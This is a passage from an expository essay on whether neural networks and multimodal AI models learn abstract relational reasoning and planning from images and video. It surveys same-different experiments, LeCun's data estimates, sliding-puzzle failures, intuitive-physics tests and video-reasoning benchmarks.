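The labelled images therefore contained enough information, but the untrained network lacked a tendency to pick out objects and compare them in the right order. Training on pictures seems to supply that tendency, but not always. The older DINO network showed no such stages on the relational task. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of earlier training matters more than the method. Even with both additions, accuracy fell to 77.4% when familiar shapes appeared in new colours.

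### Small networks and a different way of learning

Networks can also learn the same-different relation without huge collections of pictures. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) took the small convolutional networks of 2018 and trained them in two ways on the same images, which showed ten kinds of shape.

Ordinary training looks for a single set of internal numbers φ that makes the total error Σ Lₜ(φ) small, where Lₜ is the error on shapes of kind t. The alternative, called meta-learning, looks for a good starting point θ. From there, the network takes a small learning step on a few labelled examples of one kind of shape, and the training makes the error after that step small:

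Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

Here ∇Lₜ(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. In effect, the training teaches the network to learn about new shapes from four to ten examples at a time.

After ordinary training, the networks scored close to chance, even on kinds of shape included in that training. After meta-learning, a six-layer network scored about 95% on most kinds of shape left out of its training. It scored lower on arrows, straight lines and scrambled figures, but did better than chance even on lines, where much larger ResNets had failed.

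The network's design therefore allowed it to represent sameness, although many people had concluded after 2018 that the design was the obstacle. Ordinary training did little to develop this ability. The crows' varied practice at matching may have helped them in a similar way.

### Passing on only the comparisons

Another approach builds comparison into the network. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that passes only the relations between items from perception to later reasoning, so the part of the network that makes the decision never receives the items themselves.

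Suppose the perceptual part turns each item into two numbers, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and X = (0.6, 0.8). To compare two items, the network multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers and adds the results. Comparing A with A gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and comparing X with X gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Comparing A with B gives 0. The network then forms a similarity matrix for each pair, written here as one row.

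| Pair | 1st with 1st | 1st with 2nd | 2nd with 1st | 2nd with 2nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XX | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

AA and XX now have the same matrix, which differs from the matrix for AB. Anything the rest of the network learns about AA therefore also applies to XX, even when X is a shape absent from its training. Longer patterns work the same way, so "la di la" gets the same matrix as any other ABA string. Real codes are less exact than these examples, since different items rarely score exactly 0.

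One network with a bottleneck that Webb and colleagues review learned relational patterns from as few as four examples, and it still worked when researchers withheld 95 of 100 objects from its training. It also learned to count somewhat as children do, slowly up to about four and then rapidly after five, whereas a transformer took about as long to learn each number as the last.

Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, tested a network that passes on only a matrix of how similar the items are to each other. When it had to judge whether two rows of new shapes followed the same pattern, it scored 97.7%, against 50.3% for an ordinary transformer. But when it had to report whether two items shared a colour, a shape, both or neither, it scored 47.2%, against the transformer's 89.1%. A single similarity score doesn't show whether two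 items match in colour or in shape, and the network passes on no other information about them.

The simple matrix is also symmetric: comparing A with B gives the same number as comparing B with A. This works for "same" but not for "larger than", or for the unequal roles in "John loves Mary" that Penn and colleagues consider distinctively human. Later designs give each item two codes, one for each side of the comparison. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025) nevertheless warns that bottlenecks may struggle with more complex relations. Webb and colleagues suggest a leakier bottleneck as a model of people, whose reasoning mixes relations with concrete details.

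The results from networks with a bottleneck support Gentner's view that comparison matters more than words, since these networks have no words. But their designers built the comparison in, so the results don't show that a learner could acquire it by looking. Very large models seem to succeed without a bottleneck. According to *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), the strongest vision-language models score at the top of the scale on tests of matching by order of colour or size. These models also learned from text, so their success doesn't show what images contributed.

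### Learning from a child's camera

A network trained on 400 million pictures is given far more pictures than any child could look through, so other researchers have trained networks on video from cameras worn on young children's heads. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, which Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published in 2024. That team used 61 hours of one child's video. The image part of the network first learned from the video alone, and the researchers then trained the whole network to match video frames to what people were saying at the time.

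In the test, the network had to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP scored only 66.7% on the same test, partly because words like "floor" and "hand" fit several of the pictures.

In 2026 Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with three children and about 500 hours of video. To process the images, they used vision transformers that Emin Orhan had trained on each child's video with DINO, a method that needs no labels. They tested each network on 41 categories from the same child's videos, and on photographs of objects against a white background.

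| Child | Hours of video | Own videos | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 221 | 51% | 36–37% |
| A | 141 | 43% | 30% |
| Y | 137 | 49% | 28% |

The networks learned some categories, but little of this carried over to the photographs. Child A's network probably did worst on the child's own videos because A's parents often talked to each other about things not in view.

These scores don't measure whether the model learned relations, because Vong and Lake tested mainly concrete nouns, such as "knee", "kitchen" and "banana". They explain that verbs are hard to test because words like "run" and "jump" are mostly paired with blurred frames, and that camera footage is a less reliable guide to adjectives for relational properties. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) extends this work to BabyView, a larger collection of infants' video, and notes that it is still unclear how robust and general such word learning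 is.

### Chicks, ducklings and what a child does

Chicks allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can control everything the birds see from hatching. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reviews experiments in which chicks grew up with a single object, visible from a limited range of angles, and could then recognise it from new angles. Machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to recognise objects.

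That contrast is less stark than it sounds, since a chick that walks around its enclosure sees even a single object from many slightly different angles. The ducklings that imprinted on sameness are harder to explain this way. They had seen almost nothing before, so they can hardly have learned from experience how to compare things. They probably hatched with something that functions like a relational bottleneck. If so, their success counts against the idea that perceptual learning produced their grasp of the relation, even though perception was their only input.

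The results from neural networks are similar. Some networks learned a number of object categories from 61 hours of footage of a toddler's life. The networks that learned relations well were trained on vast numbers of images, were trained with a method that rewarded generalising, or were designed to make comparisons. This difference may be partly due to how the networks were tested, because Vong and Lake didn't test theirs on relations.

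A defender of perceptual learning can also reply that head-camera video is a poor substitute for a child's experience. The *SAYCam* project recorded the three children over about two years. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day, even the 221 hours from child S cover little more than 2% of the child's waking time between 6 and 32 months. The network receives still frames from those hours, and it can't touch anything.

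The network may be limited less by the unrecorded hours of the child's life than by its inability to handle objects. When Vong and Lake gave it about three and a half times as much data from the same child, its score on the 22 categories rose only from 56.9% to 63.2%. More varied video might help more, but no amount of video would let the network act. Vong and Lake list learning from actions and social interaction among the things their networks lack. A toddler can pick up two cups, hold them side by side and turn one until it lines up with the other. Gentner thinks this kind of comparison reveals a relation. The recordings used for training include such a comparison only if the child happened to make it while the camera was running.

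## The expectation that images would repair planning failures, 2023 to 2025

The vision networks that learned relations needed labelled examples or special training as well as images. Language models seemed better placed to benefit from images because they had already learned a great deal from text. By 2024 the leading AI companies' models could read pictures, but they still made elementary planning mistakes. They would lose track of a piece halfway through a puzzle, or move one into an occupied square. Because people learn how objects move by watching and handling them, many expected that a model trained on enough images or video would stop making such mistakes.

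### LeCun's arithmetic

The best-known argument for learning from the senses compares how much data a language model and a small child take in. It comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He estimates the child's share as follows:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × bytes per second per fibre

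The 16,000 hours are the time a child has spent awake by age four, at 11 hours a day. The assumed rate per fibre has changed. The table compares the slides of LeCun (2024) with those of LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*.

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text in total | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
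| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's vision in total | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Vision divided by text | about 55 | about 1.2 |

In 2024 LeCun estimated that the child had seen over 50 times as much data as the model had read. A year and a half later he estimated that the child was barely ahead, mostly because he had cut the assumed rate per fibre by a factor of ten. He was still using the lower figures in July 2026, when he put both totals at about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

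LeCun's current figure of 2 megabytes per second is probably better than his old one of 20. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 10⁷ bits per second for one human retina, or 2.5 megabytes per second for two eyes. The paper nevertheless repeats the claim that a four-year-old has taken in fifty times as much data as the text in the largest training sets.

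A four-year-old and a large language model have taken in about the same number of bytes but are good at very different things. LeCun can therefore no longer base his argument on the quantity of data, and has to argue that what the child sees is more useful than what the model reads.

### Why bytes are a poor measure

Most of what a child sees repeats what the child saw a moment earlier. By LeCun's formula, a child takes in as many bytes in an hour of looking at a bedroom wall as in an hour of watching someone build a tower of blocks. Text contains repetition too, so a fair comparison would compress both, and nobody knows how much a learner could use of what remained in each.

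The podcaster Lex Fridman put a version of this objection to LeCun in 2024, suggesting that language is already a compressed record of what people know. LeCun replied, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, real or simulated, and that people plan physical tasks by imagining the results of their actions, without using words. This may be true, but it is a different argument, because it doesn't depend on how much information the optic nerve carries.

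Other ways of counting give very different answers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but produce only about ten bits per second of behaviour. At the lower rate, a child would learn about 72 megabytes in four years, less than a millionth of the model's text. That surely understates what the child learns, since a child can learn things without acting on them, and researchers dispute the ten-bit figure. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) instead converts images into an equivalent number of text tokens, and by that measure adding images and video would not greatly change its estimate of the world's stock of training data.

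Blind children are a further problem for the argument, because they learn to reason with almost none of the data it counts.

LeCun's examples of animals are more persuasive than his arithmetic. He often points out that any house cat can plan complex actions, and since a cat has no language to learn from, this shows that planning doesn't need language. But a cat may owe much of this ability to evolution, just as ducklings seem to hatch ready to compare things, so the example doesn't show that cats learn to plan by looking.

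### LeCun did not expect ordinary image training to work

LeCun does not support simply adding pictures to language models. He told Fridman that the vision extensions of 2024 were "basically hacks", because developers did not train them on video or in a way that would teach them how the world works. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says much the same about cutting video into squares, turning the squares into tokens and having a gigantic model predict the next frames.

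LeCun wants models to predict an abstract description of a scene, because most of a video is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, nothing in the earlier frames determines the texture of the carpet that appears next. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame. An abstract description can leave out unpredictable details such as the carpet's texture. The video model V-JEPA 2 follows this approach.

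In LeCun's account of planning, a system with a world model can search for a sequence of actions that it predicts will reach the goal. He says that a pure language model does no such search, and he does not count systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best as pure language models.

LeCun has kept to this view. He left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models. In a September 2026 keynote, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* prints in Chinese, he advised computer-vision researchers to stop working on language models. So when a language model also trained on images fails to plan, the failure is evidence against the hope that images would be enough, but not against LeCun's view.

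### Puzzles, games and a jacket pocket

In April 2025 the writer Kaj Sotala posted *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post collected examples of such failures, in which leading models failed at things he thought many schoolchildren could do.

One example was a sliding puzzle that several models failed. Another came from a user who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe in a single conversation. The user won with forks, moves that threaten to complete two lines at once so that the opponent can block only one. The model kept losing to them despite encouragement to try new strategies. In the last game, it conceded to a fork when it could have won on its next move.

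The third example, which involved no board, came from a story Sotala was writing with Anthropic's Claude. A character left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket, but later in the same scene Claude had her touch the item in her pocket.

### The sliding puzzle, move by move

The sliding puzzle has six named pieces on a three-by-three grid. A piece can move one square up, down, left or right if that square is empty, and the task is to get from the first arrangement to the second in as few moves as possible.

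| | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle row | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom row | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

A simple sum gives a minimum. Sun has to get from the top left corner to the centre, which is one square across and one down, so it needs at least two moves. Leaf needs three, Bell three, Snake two, Star two and Flower three:

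2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15

Each move takes one piece one square, so no solution can be shorter than 15 moves. Here is a solution with exactly 15, where a dash marks an empty square.

| Moves | What moves | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Star up | Sun, Leaf, Star | Bell, Snake, – | –, Flower, – |
| 2–3 | Flower right, up | Sun, Leaf, Star | Bell, Snake, Flower | –, –, – |
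| 4–6 | Bell down, right, right | Sun, Leaf, Star | –, Snake, Flower | –, –, Bell |
| 7 | Snake left | Sun, Leaf, Star | Snake, –, Flower | –, –, Bell |
| 8–10 | Leaf down, down, left | Sun, –, Star | Snake, –, Flower | Leaf, –, Bell |
| 11–12 | Sun right, down | –, –, Star | Snake, Sun, Flower | Leaf, –, Bell |
| 13 | Star left | –, Star, – | Snake, Sun, Flower | Leaf, –, Bell |
| 14 | Flower up | –, Star, Flower | Snake, Sun, – | Leaf, –, Bell |
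| 15 | Snake up | Snake, Star, Flower | –, Sun, – | Leaf, –, Bell |

Since nothing shorter is possible, this solution is optimal.

The solver needs to see little more than where each piece starts and which squares are next to each other. Sotala typed the grid as words, so the models had no image to misread. But a person sees typed rows as a layout, with Leaf directly above Snake, while a language model receives one sequence and has to work out that the square below is three places later.

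Tracking the board takes more work because the solver must update the pieces' positions after every move, and a single slip makes later moves illegal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet slipped when it described its seventh move as taking Snake to a square that Snake already occupied. Snake then disappeared from its diagram, and when Snake came back, Star was missing. All four other models Sotala tried moved a piece diagonally at some point.

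The solver also has to look ahead. Suppose the first five moves are Bell down, Sun down, Star up, Leaf left and Star left. Each brings a piece closer to its target, but now Sun needs Snake's square, and Snake can only get closer to its own target through the squares that Sun and Star occupy. Some piece will have to move away from its target, so a 15-move solution is no longer possible.

The sum is the abstract part because it covers every possible solution without anyone having to look at one, and it would work equally well for numbered tiles or parked cars. GPT-4.5 used no such argument. It moved pieces until they matched the target and gave 30 as the minimum number of moves. No legal solution can have 30 moves, because every legal move changes the total remaining distance by exactly one, so getting from 15 to 0 always takes an odd number of moves.

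Images might have helped with the layout, and perhaps with tracking, but it is harder to see how they would have supplied the sum. The puzzle also does not require the kind of world model that LeCun wants machines to learn from video, because the whole rule for what happens when a piece moves fits in one sentence of text.

LeCun has another explanation for such failures that doesn't involve vision. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each step, and errors are independent, an answer with n steps is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He applies this formula to tokens, but it works for moves too. With a 5% chance of error per move, a model would make 15 correct moves in a row only 46% of the time. The formula assumes the model never repairs a mistake, but a model that notices an illegal move can go back. Claude reported checking its solution several times but did not catch the error.

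### What the commenters thought was missing

Sotala concluded that the models were failing to generalize. He thought a little training would fix any one of these mistakes, but he found it worrying that so much training on similar tasks hadn't already fixed them. In his view, a model tends to apply a familiar pattern without checking that it fits. He listed spatial reasoning as one of several possible problems, citing the item in the pocket and the vanishing puzzle pieces.

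His best evidence is that Claude had a method for solving the puzzle. When he first asked how to find the shortest solution to this kind of puzzle, Claude named a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the board, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. This resembles Kroupin and Carey's four-year-olds, some of whom could match relations but didn't do so until a game had changed what they looked for. More visual experience wouldn't obviously help a learner that already has the right method but doesn't try it.

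Seth Herd, a researcher who has written about giving language models memory and other add-on systems, replied that no breakthrough was necessary. He had once thought that language models would need a separate vision system to solve tic-tac-toe and sliding puzzles the way people do, but now thought they needed "just more multimodal training". He still expected the models to remain relatively bad at basically spatial tasks, but thought they could learn useful tricks for the ones that mattered.

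Herd added that Claude and o1-preview were weak at spatial puzzles because they weren't multimodal. He was wrong about Claude, which could already read images. Some image training had therefore not prevented the failure, but this doesn't refute his view, since he was asking for more of it.

Another commenter suggested that people find the puzzle easy because thousands of hours of experience have taught them that things move to neighbouring places and that two objects can't occupy the same place. This fits the models' mistakes well, but the models could state the rule against diagonal moves and recognised their violations when Sotala pointed them out. So they had the knowledge in some form and failed to apply it while solving the puzzle.

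One reader tested the comparison by solving the puzzle only in writing, without drawing pictures or copying text. They tried to move Star into a square occupied by Leaf, forgot that Star had moved, and confused the current board with the target, but eventually reached a 15-move solution. This is only one person's attempt, but it suggests that a lifetime of seeing doesn't prevent tracking errors when there is no board to look at. People may do well at such puzzles partly because they can keep looking at the board, which is different from having learned from what they saw in the past.

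Newer models soon solved the puzzle. A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 wrote a breadth-first search, a program that lists every board reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until the target appears. The six pieces can be arranged in only 60,480 ways, so a computer can run this search quickly. Another commenter found that o1 did the same, and noted that its image training may have been irrelevant. A third got a valid 15-move solution from o4-mini and suspected that it had also written a program. When asked to prove that 15 was the minimum, o4-mini cited a search instead of giving the simple sum.

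These successes are not evidence for visual learning, because the program handles the pieces as symbols and doesn't need images of them. The program combines a rule for what each action does with a search for the goal, which is roughly what LeCun thinks language models lack. But the models wrote it in code and did not have to learn it from video.

Another commenter's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why running the program matters. The model described a breadth-first search correctly but answered 23 moves without running one.

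Models also improved at tic-tac-toe. Later in 2025, a commenter reported that GPT-5 still lost in the usual way, while the version that reasons at length before answering blocked the fork. A couple of games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the longer reasoning made the difference.

### Tests with images

SpatialEval, a 2024 benchmark, presented spatial questions about maps, mazes and grids as text, images, or both. Adding an image to the text often did little to improve the models' answers. The text already contained the information needed, which makes this result less surprising. But people usually find a maze easier to solve from a drawing than from a written description, and the models did not seem to get that benefit.

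Wu, Zhao and colleagues built *VSP*, a benchmark presented at a computer-vision conference in 2025, to find out why models fail at planning from images. In one task, the model sees a picture of a square grid and must give a path to the goal that avoids holes. In another, it sees stacks of coloured blocks and must rearrange them, moving only the top block of a stack each time. The table shows how often six models succeeded without worked examples.

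| Model | 3×3 maze | 8×8 maze | Blocks, at least 1 move | Blocks, at least 7 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 55% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 23% | 71% | 3% |
| Claude 3 | 52% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 71% | 28% | 89% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 31% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93% | 27% | 85% | 7% |

All six models could read images, and all failed most of the large mazes. Each company's newer model did better than its older one, but the developers had changed many things besides the image training between versions, so the scores can't show what caused the improvement.

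Wu and colleagues also tested the skills involved separately. Claude 3.7 picked the right written description of a maze from four options 97% of the time, but it may have ruled out the others using a few obvious differences, without reading every square correctly. When asked whether a particular square contained a hole, it was right only 72% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It correctly judged whether a given path was safe 79% of the time. That question was meant to test reasoning, but the model still had to read the maze from an image.

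To separate perception from reasoning, Wu and colleagues replaced the images with text that described the same boards. Performance improved on every task, so reading the images was a large part of the problem. But better perception alone would not have been enough, because Gemini still did poorly on the tasks that required reasoning, even when the text gave the exact position of everything.

This experiment compares images with text at test time. It can't show whether earlier training on images made the models better or worse at reasoning in text, which was the subject of Herd's suggestion. Answering that requires a text-only baseline, which neither SpatialEval nor *VSP* trained.

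Training on the tasks themselves had a much larger effect for at least one model. Wu and colleagues trained two smaller models on 10,000 examples per task. LLaVA's success rate rose from 5% to 60% on mazes and from 1% to 97% on blocks, while InternLM's rose only from 11% to 17% on mazes and from 0% to 9% on blocks. The gains are consistent with Sotala's view that training can fix a particular failure. But they may not reflect much understanding of mazes, because the trained LLaVA could tell whether a given square contained a hole only 53% of the time.

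## Models that reason in images and video, 2024 to 2026

Video models are a better test of what can be learned from perception than language models that accept images, because those language models learned so much from text. Video models learn from footage of objects moving, colliding and disappearing behind one another, and some train without any words. If perceptual learning is enough for abstract reasoning, the evidence should be clearest in these models.

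### Predicting pixels and predicting features

What a video model learns depends partly on how its trainers score its guesses about the parts of a video they have hidden or covered with noise.

The most direct method is to compare pixels. The model guesses the colour of every hidden point, and training reduces the squared difference from the real video. This rewards accuracy about everything in the frame, so a model can reduce its error by getting the leaves of a tree right while ignoring the ball that rolls underneath. It also rewards guessing an average when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a point is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Guessing either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives 0.25, so the best guess is a grey that never occurs. Video generators avoid the grey by starting from random noise and settling on one sharp outcome, but they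 still have to produce irrelevant details such as the leaves.

V-JEPA, the model family that follows LeCun's approach, predicts features instead. An encoder f turns video into lists of numbers, and a predictor p uses the numbers for the visible part to guess those for the hidden part. Training reduces the distance

‖p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part)‖

where f̄ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. (The slow copy helps to prevent a useless solution in which the encoder gives every video the same numbers and the error falls to zero.) As LeCun intended, the encoder can keep the path of the ball and drop the fluttering of the leaves. But this target doesn't directly reward the model for representing objects or rules.

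### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists also use looking time to test what infants know about objects. In the violation-of-expectation method, infants see two events that are alike except that one is impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and then either comes out the other side or vanishes. Infants who look longer when it vanishes presumably expected it to go on existing.

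In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA a similar test. The model received the first frames of a video and predicted the features of the next ones. The distance between the predicted and actual features measured its "surprise", and the model passed if this distance was larger for the impossible video than for the possible one. Guessing would score 50%. On three sets of test videos, V-JEPA scored 98% (IntPhys), 66% (GRASP) and 62% (InfLevel). A model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks. So did two language models that can process video, though they had to say in words which video was impossible.

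The V-JEPA result is some of the best evidence from machines that perceptual learning alone can produce a general expectation. The model trained without labels or words on ordinary footage such as cooking tutorials, while many of the test scenes were computer-generated. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner doesn't need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics.

The results were uneven, though. Smaller versions of V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist and whether they need support, but they were not reliably better than untrained networks at detecting violations involving collisions or one solid object passing through another. The scores are also best-case results, because the researchers chose the amount of preceding video that gave each model its highest score on each physical property. The comparison with pixel prediction was not controlled,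 because the two models had trained on different videos.

One version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video and still scored over 70% on every property considered in that experiment. The training always processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model must have gone through those 128 hours about two thousand times. It therefore processed far more video than a baby sees in a month, although less of it was unique.

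A harder test, IntPhys 2, soon gave a very different result. It has moving shadows, more natural obstructions and, in some videos, a moving camera. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested four models on it, including one they had trained on the *SAYCam* recordings from children's head cameras.

| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
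|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | children's cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |

People score about 96%. The last model in the table, which Garrido and colleagues trained on 128 hours of video, detected vanishing objects in simple scenes but scored close to chance in more realistic ones. Training on a vast amount of video or on video from a child's point of view made little difference, and predicting features no longer gave an advantage.

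The way surprise is measured may partly explain the poor results. Su and colleagues found that surprise rose and fell similarly in the possible and impossible videos, so a little noise could determine which had the higher average. When the camera moves, errors about shadows and edges may outweigh the error about a missing ball. The models might therefore have learned more than the test can detect, but these results offer little evidence of that. Both teams suggest that learners may need to act on objects as well as watch them.

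### Copying the nearest example

A model can notice that something is wrong without knowing the rule that makes it wrong. To test whether video generators learn such rules, Bingyi Kang and colleagues in 2024 trained them on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to simple laws of mechanics, then tested them on motions outside the range used in training.

The position of an object moving at constant speed is x₀ + vt, where x₀ is its starting position, v is its speed and t is the time. This holds for any speed, so a model that had learned it could continue a motion slower than any it had trained on. The models did very well within the training range and failed outside it. They imitated the most similar training example, with similarity depending most on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape.

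This resembles what Kroupin and Carey found in four-year-olds, who match cards by their obvious features until a game teaches them not to. But the children could match by a relation instead, while these models showed no sign of having learned the law. The experiment used models trained only on simple simulations, so it doesn't show what a much larger model learns from varied real video.

### Veo 3 without task training

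Larger models soon seemed to do much better. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Google's video generator Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specially trained for. From a picture and an instruction, the model produced an eight-second video that started from the picture. The paper included 62 informal tests with 12 attempts each. Veo 3 used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium in 11 of 12 attempts, steered a robot to a target in 7, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only 1.

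In the maze task, the model had to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. A program checked the video frame by frame and rejected it if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If a model has a probability p of solving a maze on each try and the tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in ten with probability

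1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 78% when p is about 14%. The true rate for a single attempt could be higher, because some mazes are easier than others, but the 78% doesn't mean that Veo 3 usually solves a small maze on one try.

Google's service also complicates the results by using a language model to rewrite instructions before they reach Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the sudoku puzzles. It is less likely to have solved the mazes, because they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve them from the picture alone. When Gemini received the mazes as text, however, it beat Veo 3 on the small ones and fell behind only on 9×9 grids.

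The researchers also gave Veo 3 visual analogies, which are closer to relational match-to-sample. The model saw an object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. Veo 3 could often do this when the change was in colour or size. For reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, and taking the most common answer from several attempts made the score worse. Veo 3 did tend to reflect or rotate the object, but along the wrong axis. So it registered what kind of change had happened without carrying over the exact relation. (Veo 2 tended just to copy the object.)

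### Training on a million puzzles

A model that does poorly without special training might have the ability but fail to identify the task, as some children do. One way to check is to train it on many visual puzzles and then test it on new kinds. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (VBVR, 2026) provides 150 kinds of task and about a million training videos. The tasks include rotating shapes, completing patterns, and fetching a key to open a door of the same colour. The researchers trained the open video model Wan2.2 on up to half a million examples, then tested it on new examples of 50 familiar kinds of task and on 50 new kinds.

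| Training examples | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 |

The values in both columns stop rising after 200,000 examples. People did slightly better on the new kinds than on the familiar ones, so the new kinds were not simply harder. The paper links the remaining gap to Kang and colleagues' finding that more training alone doesn't turn a video model into a model of the world.

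The table also shows that most of the benefit of training the video model carried over to new kinds of task. Training raised its score by 0.348 on familiar kinds and by 0.281 on new ones. Before training, the model already scored 0.083 lower on the new kinds.

It is less clear that the model's gains on new tasks came from reasoning. Before training, Wan2.2 often changed the background or the objects while carrying out an instruction, which spoils any puzzle. After training, it learned to change only what the instruction required. That skill would raise scores on almost every task, including new ones. The scoring also gives partial credit. In the key task, moving through the maze earns 30% of the marks, collecting the key 35%, reaching the right door 25%, and doing things in the right order 10%. A video in which the agent picks up the key but never finds the door would score 0.65, more than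 the model's average on new tasks.

Some videos showed the right answer but faulty steps leading to it. In one task, the model was supposed to try pieces in a gap one at a time and reject those that didn't fit. It sometimes produced convincing trial and error that had no clear connection to the piece it chose. In the key task, the agent could flicker or split in two on a long route.

The follow-up suite has 300 kinds of task, many with several steps. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on 250 of these kinds and kept the other 50 for testing. The best video model, again based on Wan2.2, scored 0.808 on familiar kinds of task and 0.532 on new ones. The version of Wan2.2 trained on the earlier suite scored 0.486 on the same new tasks, so a much wider range of training tasks helped only a little.

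Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, which had no training on the suite, scored 0.480 on the kinds of task the trained model had practised and 0.648 on the new kinds. Several other commercial models without that training also did better on the new kinds. The new tasks therefore seem to be easier, at least for these models, yet the trained model's score fell from 0.808 on the practised kinds to 0.532 on the new ones. Much of what it learned must have been specific to the kinds it had practised.

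But training also raised Wan2.2's scores on two outside tests, from 10 to 38 and from 26 to 53 out of 100. Some of the outside problems show everyday objects or robot arms, which look nothing like the training puzzles. This transfer between visual tasks is stronger evidence of general learning than the scores on the suite.

### Logic and conversation

*How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLVG-Bench, a set of more than 1,000 tasks that combine text, pictures, sound and video. It tests video models without further training. Leading models, including ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, handled some of the tasks, but they succeeded less than 25% of the time when the video had to follow from a logical inference and about 0% of the time when they had to interact with a user.

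In one interactive task, the model plays a teacher who shows a child a card with a red car and asks what colour it is. If the child says "blue", the next video should gently correct the mistake, and if the child then says "red", it should offer praise. Anyone told that the car is red could write a suitable reply without seeing it. The model fails because it has to work out what should happen next, which ordinary video generators get from the user's prompt. The 0% score is a fair measure of how far these systems are from holding a conversation in video, but it is weak evidence about whether watching video teaches reasoning.

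Video models also produced more physically plausible results when they were first given a vision-language model's explanation of the situation. This suggests that they had not learned enough physics from video to do without the explanation.

### Drawing as part of the reasoning

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Some newer models can also generate images, so they can draw the situation after each step and use the drawing to work out the next step.

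Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, studied when generating images helps a model reason. They trained separate versions of BAGEL, an open model that produces both text and images. One version drew each new situation in its chain of thought. Others described the situation in words or symbols, or left it unstated.

| Task | Did drawing help? |
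|---|---|
| Predict where the holes will be when a folded, punched sheet is opened | Yes |
| Follow a series of changes to a group of objects | Yes |
| Predict which hole a bouncing ball will enter | Yes |
| Work out how a stack of cubes looks from another side | Yes |
| Work out where a camera, objects and areas are in a real scene | For some questions |
| Solve a maze | No |
| Solve Sokoban | No |

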